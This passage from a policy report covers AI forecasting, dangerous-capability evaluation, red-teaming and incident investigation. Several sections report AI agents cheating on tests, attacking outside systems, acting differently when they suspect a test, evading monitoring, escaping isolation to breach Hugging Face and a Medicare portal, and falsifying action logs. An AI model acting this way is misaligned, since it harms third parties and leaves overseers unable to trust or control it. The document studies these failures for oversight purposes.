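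Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion using ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* reports that AI systems have not equalled its forecasters in client work, although the sample is small and the company has a commercial interest in the result. It also cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, but the 2026 rounds have superseded that evidence. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, points out that forecasters are given the current prediction-market price for some ForecastBench questions, so a system that copied the price would look very skilled. Of 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026, 442 scored worse than that price, and none clearly beat it once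 Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons.

This criticism matters for AI policy because no active market exists for questions such as whether a model will be able to design a pathogen in 18 months. All these contests also use questions that resolve within months, so they provide little evidence of skill at forecasting several years ahead. For now, AI forecasters are most useful for answering large numbers of questions. An office could ask them thousands of small questions every day and have people examine the answers that change. It would need to be somewhat cautious about systems built on the models of the companies it was forecasting.

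### The lead-time problem

A forecast is useful only if it arrives early enough for a government to respond. Suppose that a capability measure doubles every four months, and that a rule takes 18 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The measure doubles 4.5 times while officials work on the rule, and

2<sup>18/4</sup> = 2<sup>4.5</sup> ≈ 22.6.

Regulators must therefore design the rule for a level about 23 times today's. If the measure is task length and the best models can now complete eight-hour tasks, the rule has to suit models that can complete tasks of about 180 hours, or four and a half weeks of full-time work.

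The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If the measure doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated, it grows only about sixfold by the time the rule takes effect. If regulators planned for sixfold growth but the true doubling time was four months, models would pass the planned level after about ten months, nearly eight months before the rule took effect.

A rule also has to keep working after it takes effect. Two years later, and 42 months after the proposal, the measure in this example has doubled 10.5 times, to about 1,450 times its starting level. No fixed threshold will suit systems across that range. A legislature could instead set the aim in law and let a regulator revise the threshold every few months.

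Faster rule-making can do more good than better forecasting. Over a lead time of six months, a four-month doubling time implies 2.8-fold growth and a seven-month doubling time implies 1.8-fold growth, so choosing the wrong one leads to a modest error. Over 18 months, the same doubling times imply 23-fold and 6-fold growth.

### What outsiders cannot see

The calculation starts from today's level, which outsiders do not know while the strongest models remain unreleased. If the best public model is six months behind the best internal one, as in GPT-4's case, then it is 24 months behind the models that will exist when the rule takes effect. With a doubling every four months, those models will be at 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, times its level. A regulator who planned for 23 times the public model's level would be planning for roughly a third of the right level.

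Outsiders may also learn late that a trend has changed. The break Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss dates from February 2026, but the company published the figures in November. Outsiders could test the models it released in the meantime, but they could not see this sign of faster progress. A developer can have good reasons for secrecy. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that publishing the figures showed competitors more clearly where the company stood.

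### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Forecasters most want to know whether AI systems are helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. If they are, past trends will understate future progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full self-improvement is not inevitable but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes figures from November, when agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. According to OpenAI, that share had been 23% in March. In the November figures, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75%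 of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently.

These numbers measure activity better than progress. Agent-days count effort, some of which produces nothing. In the September analysis, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was unclear. Humans intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its metrics, since research has other bottlenecks, including computing power.

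*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how large the difference between effort and progress could be. Suppose AI assistance makes a developer's models improve twice as fast.

1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and better methods. If the growth of computing power has not changed, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times.
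2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become more productive by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more, perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain. On these assumptions, though, a tenfold gain in research labour would only double the rate of progress.

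Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are a poor substitute for measurement. METR (2026) cites estimates of around four times from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview and around two times from METR's own work, and notes that both sources urge great caution. METR also reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, but METR considered the survey too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

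METR later had deeper access to Anthropic. According to Cotra, its investigators found that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. But the public version of their report omits most of the evidence they found most informative. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused it. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same advance in training models to reason.

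*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen steadily. A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026).

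The three developers may be progressing at different rates, or they may be measuring different things. Each chose its own index, period and definition of success. They also have different reasons to look fast or slow, since rapid progress may please investors but worry regulators. With these disclosures, forecasters know much more than they did a year ago, but they cannot yet combine the figures into one trend.

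### Forecasting offices, reports and early-warning indicators

One remedy would be a standing public forecasting office, which would expand on the permanent monitoring function that *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* proposes. It could be modeled on the US Congressional Budget Office, which projects the federal budget under current law, estimates how a proposed bill would change it, and publishes reviews of its own past accuracy. An AI forecasting office could likewise publish dated probabilities for named capabilities, with and without a proposed restriction, and report its Brier scores every year. Because it would keep asking the same questions, it would notice a change in trend sooner than a one-off commission would.

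Such an office would need people who are already scarce. *The situation we are in* quotes a statement from inside METR that it and similar organisations feel "woefully under-resourced" and struggle to build benchmarks fast enough. A forecasting office that hired the same specialists might only move the shortage. It could reduce its need for them by commissioning tournaments and using AI forecasters for routine questions.

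The office would also need data from developers. In March 2025, METR advised the US government to prepare to require reports of training runs and deployments above a certain scale, and to measure how far leading developers had automated their research. OpenAI now argues that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improvement. Pachocki called for mandatory safety rules at the same time (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A useful report would cover the developer's strongest internal model, use tests common to all developers, and be due at fixed intervals so that companies could not time it to look good. Developers could send commercially sensitive figures to the office in confidence, and the office could publish them after a delay. Until then the public would have to trust the office, which is better than having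 to trust each company.

The third proposal is to agree in advance on indicators that trigger action, so that people don't have to argue later about what a result means. Anthropic's safety policy includes such an indicator, a threshold that is met if capabilities improve, or are likely to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is a plausible cause. In documents for its planned share listing, Anthropic wrote that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. Based on METR's findings, Cotra thinks it already has. The indicator did not prevent a dispute because applying it requires a judgment about causes, Anthropic makes that judgment, and much of the evidence is secret.

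A public version would work better if outsiders could calculate the indicator themselves and if the law specified the response, such as an inspection within 30 days. It should combine several measures, because loss and the capability indices gave conflicting results in 2026. The trigger also has to be low enough to leave time to respond. If a response takes 18 months and the measure doubles every four months, the trigger must be set at about one twenty-third of the level that causes concern, which will seem premature to many people.

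### Are forecasts too unreliable to justify restrictions?

This record gives sceptics plenty of support. Superforecasters and experts misjudged AI's progress on the Mathematical Olympiad, survey forecasts shifted by decades when the wording changed, and both loss and the bots' scores suddenly departed from their earlier trends. Forecasting that a model will have some ability is also very different from forecasting that someone will use it to cause a disaster. Sceptics can therefore question why a company should lose billions because of such estimates.

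The answer depends on what action the forecast has to justify. Suppose a dangerous capability would cause a loss of 20 units if society were unprepared, and spending 1 unit on tests and emergency powers in advance would prevent the whole loss. Preparation is worthwhile if the chance that the capability appears is above 1/20, or 5%, so forecasters whose estimates range from 10% to 60% should all support it. Now suppose the only remedy is a ban that would itself cause a loss of 10 units. The ban is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%, so the same forecasters would disagree about whether to support it.

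Unreliable forecasts can support steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as reporting duties, test development and standing powers that a government may never use. They rarely support a long prohibition by themselves. A government that does nothing for 18 months is betting that no dangerous capability will arrive before it can respond, so sceptics are less convincing when they treat inaction as neutral. Since 2021, forecasters who expected slow progress have often been wrong. Before a government forbids a particular model, though, it should have evidence from testing that model.

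## How can the danger of a new AI system be assessed?

Assessors can gather evidence about a new AI system's danger by testing its capabilities, observing its behavior, and asking specialists to attack it. They can then judge how dangerous the system is by estimating the expected harm with a risk model or by asking the developer for a safety case. All these methods are better at finding danger than at establishing safety, so the reliability of a reassuring result depends largely on how thoroughly the assessors looked and how much access the developer gave them.

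### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation gives a model tasks whose results can be checked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs such evaluations for cyberattacks. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke through a simulated company network called Zero Energy, whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do for someone who gets around those safeguards, not what they would do for an ordinary customer.

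When a model completes a dangerous task in a test, that is strong evidence that it has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because the testers may have used poor prompts or tools, or given the model too little time. Someone may later get the same model to complete the task.

A high score alone is also weak evidence that a system could cause harm. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that the model scored about 61% on a set of difficult virology questions, compared with 21.6% for human experts. A novice using the model might still be unable to do a virologist's work, because laboratory work requires skills that written questions do not measure.

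Test scores can be too low, but they can also be too high if a model cheats. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model the institute checked had sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the computer that ran the test. When a configuration error made one test impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. Asking models about their conduct did not help much, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, which slows its work. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own tool for finding cheating in transcripts may miss cases.

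Anyone with access to a model can run a capability evaluation, but specialists have to write it and then keep the questions secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI, the US government's testing centre. Scale withheld the questions because models learn tests that circulate widely. The best of about 30 models tested answered about 67% correctly. Besides measuring ability, the test gave evidence about behaviour, as the models usually answered even when they had recognised that the information could be misused.

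### Tests of behaviour

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could do something harmful or forbidden and record whether it does. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports one such test. The institute gave the model a cybersecurity exercise and checked whether it attacked outside targets, which the exercise did not permit. Another AI system simulated the whole environment, so no real systems were at risk. GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

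In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models from many developers. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

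A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of the leading models may be. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Faisal adds that Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to developers.

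Some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, found no systematic effect of such suspicion on outcomes, but one open-weight model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, that model suspected a test and still did the unsafe thing. If suspicion caused the whole difference and never arose in real use, the model's true rate of unsafe action would be 39%. The measured rate would be 36% if the model suspected one test in five, and 24% if it suspected every test.

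Testers cannot simply correct their results for a model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that several measures of this awareness in open models are barely correlated, so no single score could serve as a correction. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that assessors should narrow their safety claims once they know that a model's behaviour depends on test conditions, whatever the cause. They would then report that the model behaved safely in a given test, and leave open whether it will do so in use.

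Records of real use provide a check on how AI systems behave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. Such records are available only after people have started using a model, but a developer's internal use could supply them before release.

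Behavioural tests have stopped at least one release. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to press reports summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

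OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a developer will sometimes act on a bad result to its own disadvantage. But OpenAI itself ran the tests, set the standard and judged the results. On the same day, AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. Outsiders cannot tell whether the shelved model was much worse than GPT-6 Astra or whether OpenAI had become stricter.

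### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester still cannot rule out a failure rate just below 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a model used a million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, which is feasible for short questions that a computer can mark but hardly for tasks that take an agent all day.

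Test runs are also seldom independent. A tester who repeats 25 scenarios 40 times each has 1,000 runs, but if the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, those runs amount to only 25 trials, and the bound is about 11%. Any such bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test.

A high upper bound on a model's failure rate doesn't mean that the model is dangerous, because the true rate may be zero. An authority that demanded statistical proof of a failure rate no higher than one in a million would block almost every model, including harmless ones. How much proof to ask for depends on how bad a failure would be and how much risk is acceptable. Assessors can learn more from each trial by testing where failures are most likely.

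### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers attack a model to find its failures. In a contest Gray Swan (2025) ran with AISI, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave and succeeded 62,000 times, or about 3.4% of the time. Gray Swan reports that in a November 2026 contest, 2.8% of attempts succeeded overall and 0.3% succeeded against the most resistant model.

Even 0.3% is not much protection against persistence. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would succeed at least once with probability

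1 − 0.997<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 95%.

Contests measure how well a model resists attack but not how well the developer monitors its users. In practice, the developer may notice and block an attacker long before an attack succeeds.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists and often shows the developer what to repair. When red-teamers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how skilled they were. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants in the November contest, about 26%, broke any model. Five people working independently, each with a 26% chance of success, would all fail about 22% of the time. Professionals should do better, but few people have the expertise to test the most dangerous subjects. SecureBio used its own virologists to question GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas a public contest can draw on thousands of people to test for more ordinary kinds of misuse.

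### Quantitative risk models

Analysts can estimate harm by splitting a disaster into steps and multiplying the estimates for each step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for cyberattacks. It defines scenarios, estimates the risk of each without AI, and then estimates how a model with given benchmark scores would change each factor in the scenario. It connects the factors in a Bayesian network, which specifies how they depend on each other, and uses repeated random sampling to estimate the range of possible outcomes. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), presents the general method.

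The table shows a much simpler version with invented numbers.

| Quantity | Without the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted attacks a year | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of breaking in | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then spreading through the network | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then doing serious damage | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss from each successful attack | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected loss a year | $20 million | $120 million |

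Each factor at most doubles, but the expected loss rises sixfold. If release were conditional on better safeguards that brought the chance of breaking in back down to 0.2, the expected loss would fall by $40 million, from $120 million to $80 million.

Errors in the factors also multiply. Suppose the true value of each of the five factors could be half or double its estimate. If all five were double, the true loss would be 32 times the estimated loss, or about $3.8 billion. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical combined error would be a factor of 2<sup>√5</sup>, or about 4.7, which still leaves a range from roughly $25 million to $565 million. The combined error can be larger if the errors share a cause, for instance if the same experts were too optimistic about every step.

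Analysts can estimate the danger of a new AI system from its benchmark scores and a baseline of past harm. They do not need access to the model, so universities and insurers could do this work, though intelligence agencies may have better data on attackers. The method works best for harms with a history, such as fraud or ransomware. Unprecedented disasters have no baseline, and any scenario that nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimate.

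Even a poor estimate can make a disagreement more specific. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is "dangerous" may find that they disagree only about how many people would attempt an attack.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why all this evidence shows that the system is acceptably safe. The main claim might be that releasing a model will not lead to a major cyberattack. Narrower claims support it, each with its own evidence. The developer may argue that the model lacks the necessary ability, that safeguards will stop people from misusing it, or that the model will not misbehave even when it could. As models improve, the argument that they lack the ability is the first to fail. That argument would be hard to make for a model that broke through Zero Energy, so the developer would have to rely on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

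Nuclear plants and railways have used safety cases for decades, but their engineers have longer records of how parts fail than AI developers do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) rethinks the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI and draws on work from the wider safety field, including "dynamic" cases that engineers update throughout a system's life. AI developers would need similar cases, because they keep changing a model and its safeguards after release.

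Only the developer has enough information to write a full safety case, which is an argument that the model is safe. But a developer whose product depends on that conclusion will look for reasons to believe it. Some researchers therefore propose that developers publish an estimate of the risk instead. Outside reviewers would have to challenge either document.

The possibility of a flawed argument also limits how much safety a case can establish. Suppose a case concludes that the chance of disaster is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then

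0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or 11 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Making the case's own figure even smaller would hardly help, whereas a reviewer who halved the chance of a mistake would nearly halve the total.

There is little evidence on how reliable such reviewers would be. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had ten safety researchers rate 135 research proposals, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences between proposals matched other researchers' 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% for judgments made with strong confidence, but only 49% overall. Discussion seems to have helped the researchers recognise which of their judgments were more reliable, but not to agree more overall.

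Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs in which one proposal had a clear advantage. They estimate that experienced researchers would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best of the AI models they tested, picked it 60% of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. These results give an authority little reason yet to trust AI reviewers to clear a backlog of safety cases.

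One commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that both sides had too few resources, because the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The study's schedule supports that figure. Experts with weeks to examine a safety case might agree more often, and judging which research is promising is a different task from finding a flaw in an argument. However, high agreement would not show that the reviewers were right.

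### What an outside assessor needs

The public can use a model only with its safeguards in place. To find out what the model can do without them, assessors need a version that lacks them and, for some work, the weights. Assessors who can adjust the weights can retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, and can study its internal workings. Developers worry about theft, so this work may have to take place on the developers' own computers.

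SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how this access can reveal a hidden weakness. OpenAI provided versions with full safeguards, with the separate biological filters switched off, and with no biological safeguards. With only the filters off, an early version refused 2.1% of requests in a test about evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders, although earlier models had refused every one. The filters still blocked those requests in the full product, so a tester with ordinary access would not have noticed the problem. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused them all.

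The assessors had little time. They got access on 26 October 2026, reported preliminary findings four days later, and received updated versions close to the final product on 6 November. They delivered their final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. In those 18 days of work, the assessors found a weakness and had it repaired, but they had only a week to test the updated versions. AISI warns that faster release cycles may not leave outside evaluators enough time for the checks needed for a high-confidence result.

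Logs and conversations with staff are useful because many questions only come up during the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of a visit to OpenAI after a security incident. Three investigators planned to spend two days there but spent six, because the company invited them back twice and gave them a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. The report includes a statement about what OpenAI had redacted. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR acknowledged that OpenAI was generous, but another company could refuse similar access.

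Government assessors have a different weakness if nobody can check their work. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities. The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The criteria for choosing trusted partners are not public either.

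The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they depend on money from the government rather than from developers. They could tell the agencies that a classified test was badly designed, but the public would still have to trust the result. The process also covers only cyber capabilities. Publishing the method, the error rates and a summary of each assessment would let more people check the work without revealing the test questions.

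### Can experts settle their disagreements?

More tests will not necessarily make experts agree. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1% and another puts it at 50%. They then see a test result that is five times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, each expert's odds are multiplied by five, so the first moves to about 5% and the second to 83%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. If the result were 1,000 times as likely from a dangerous model, they would move to 91% and 99.9%. Agreement therefore requires tests on which dangerous and safe models would give very different results, and few existing tests come close.

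Scientific panels can help experts work out which tests to use. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, collects the evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards without recommending policies. But *The Evaluation Differential* points out that the report does not explain which safety claims still hold once assessors know that a model behaves differently in tests than in use.

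The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and they write a yearly report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The UN's wide membership gives the panel a broader mandate than that of a report backed by fewer governments. But the United States, home to several of the leading developers, voted against appointing its members, and the panel cannot make a company hand over evidence.

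Both bodies resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for the UN since 1988. The IPCC gives certain words fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, so that readers can see how sure its scientists are. Its history also shows how slowly a consensus can form. In 1990 it thought that clear detection of the enhanced greenhouse effect was probably at least a decade away, and it did not call human influence on warming "unequivocal" until 2021.

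Climate scientists had advantages that AI assessors lack. They could use physics to predict roughly what would happen, many groups could measure the same atmosphere, and most of the data were public. AI researchers have no comparable theory, the most capable models belong to a few companies, and a model may be out of date before a yearly report about it appears. The World Internet Conference says that even the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain insufficiently understood. An AI panel that waited for the kind of agreement the IPCC reached in 2021 would be too late for many of the decisions it was meant to inform.

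A panel could do more good by settling methods. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. The panel could recommend standard tests, specify how many trials each one needs, and ask experts who disagree to write down beforehand which results would change their minds. Assessors who have 18 days with a new model could then spend that time testing it.

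## Who investigates when AI systems go wrong?

Some failures will appear only after people start using a model, however well assessors examine it beforehand. The authority that approved the model then needs someone to find out what happened and why. In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI got into other organisations' computers several times. No public body comparable to an air accident investigator examined the company's records, so most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself or from researchers it invited.

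### What a permitting authority learns from incidents

Incident reports correct the risk estimate behind a permission. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an authority lets a developer use a model internally for 100,000 tasks. The authority thinks there is a 90% chance that the model takes a seriously harmful action once in a million tasks, and a 10% chance that it does so once in 100,000. The expected number of incidents is 0.1 at the lower rate and 1 at the higher rate. If *k* independent incidents then occur, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

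10<sup>*k*</sup> × e<sup>−0.9</sup>.

One reported incident raises the authority's estimate of the probability of the higher rate from 10% to 31%, and three raise it to 98%. But if three incidents occur and the developer reports none, the authority will lower its estimate from 10% to 4%. Missing reports can therefore be worse than having no reporting system, because the authority mistakes the lack of reports for evidence of safety.

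Reports also show which safeguards failed. Before July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that checked its agents' written reasoning for misconduct, but according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it did not run them on the tests that led to that month's break-in at Hugging Face. The monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted OpenAI's security team more than a day before the breach. An authority that had made monitoring a condition of its permission would learn from such a report that the condition left a gap.

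It could then reopen the permission and either suspend the activity, add conditions or ask for a new safety case. This is easier if the permission states in advance which incidents will lead to a review. A long, complete record with few incidents would also be a good reason to relax the conditions.

### How aviation separates investigators from regulators

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and writes the safety rules. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents, because a mistake by the regulator may have helped cause them. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, but the board runs the investigation. It publishes the probable cause and makes recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. Under international rules, investigators in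 other countries must also be independent, and the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

Pilots report near misses through a separate channel. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit it on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then funded a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes names before it shares a report. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

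No investigator of AI incidents has the powers of the US National Transportation Safety Board, and there is no publicly run, legally protected channel for reporting near misses. AI developers also have no common standard for the records they must keep, whereas aircraft carry recorders built to survive a crash.

### The July break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late May, one team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an improvised message board and some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Their staff repaired the affected service, and the tests resumed.

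OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and made its involvement public the next day.

Outsiders could ask for an explanation but had no quick way to compel one. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The company published it on 26 August, 36 days after admitting its involvement, alongside a separate report by METR and the research group Redwood Research. That is comparable to the roughly 30 days in which air accident investigators are expected to produce a preliminary report. But OpenAI had considerable influence over what METR and Redwood Research could examine.

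METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had started with impossible test questions and looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal answers. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment.

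OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and the investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. But OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed to cover only seven questions. These did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. The agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own research systems was also out of scope. METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes.

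The records also had flaws. METR found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts that agents had experimented with falsifying the log of their actions, apparently always as small tests. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, and many had small gaps. They were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors but not lying, and warn that they might not have noticed if it had lied.

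Unlike NTSB investigators, METR also depends on good relations with developers. It acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing. It still stands by its conclusions.

OpenAI itself decided what to change. It withdrew the main model from research use, paused one kind of training for the models it planned to release next, and tightened its monitoring. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Lawsuits over the incident may bring out more evidence, but their purpose is to settle who is liable, and they may take years.

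### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days later.

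News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to tell Australia, and the last nine passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation first but should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

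The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

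Services Australia could confirm the weakness in its own portal, but the records of what the agent had done and why belonged to OpenAI. After a senator's request, the government released almost 100 pages of its own correspondence, but parliament had no equally simple way to obtain OpenAI's. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach strengthened the government's case for introducing AI safety legislation in 2027.

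### The cases that OpenAI chose to publish

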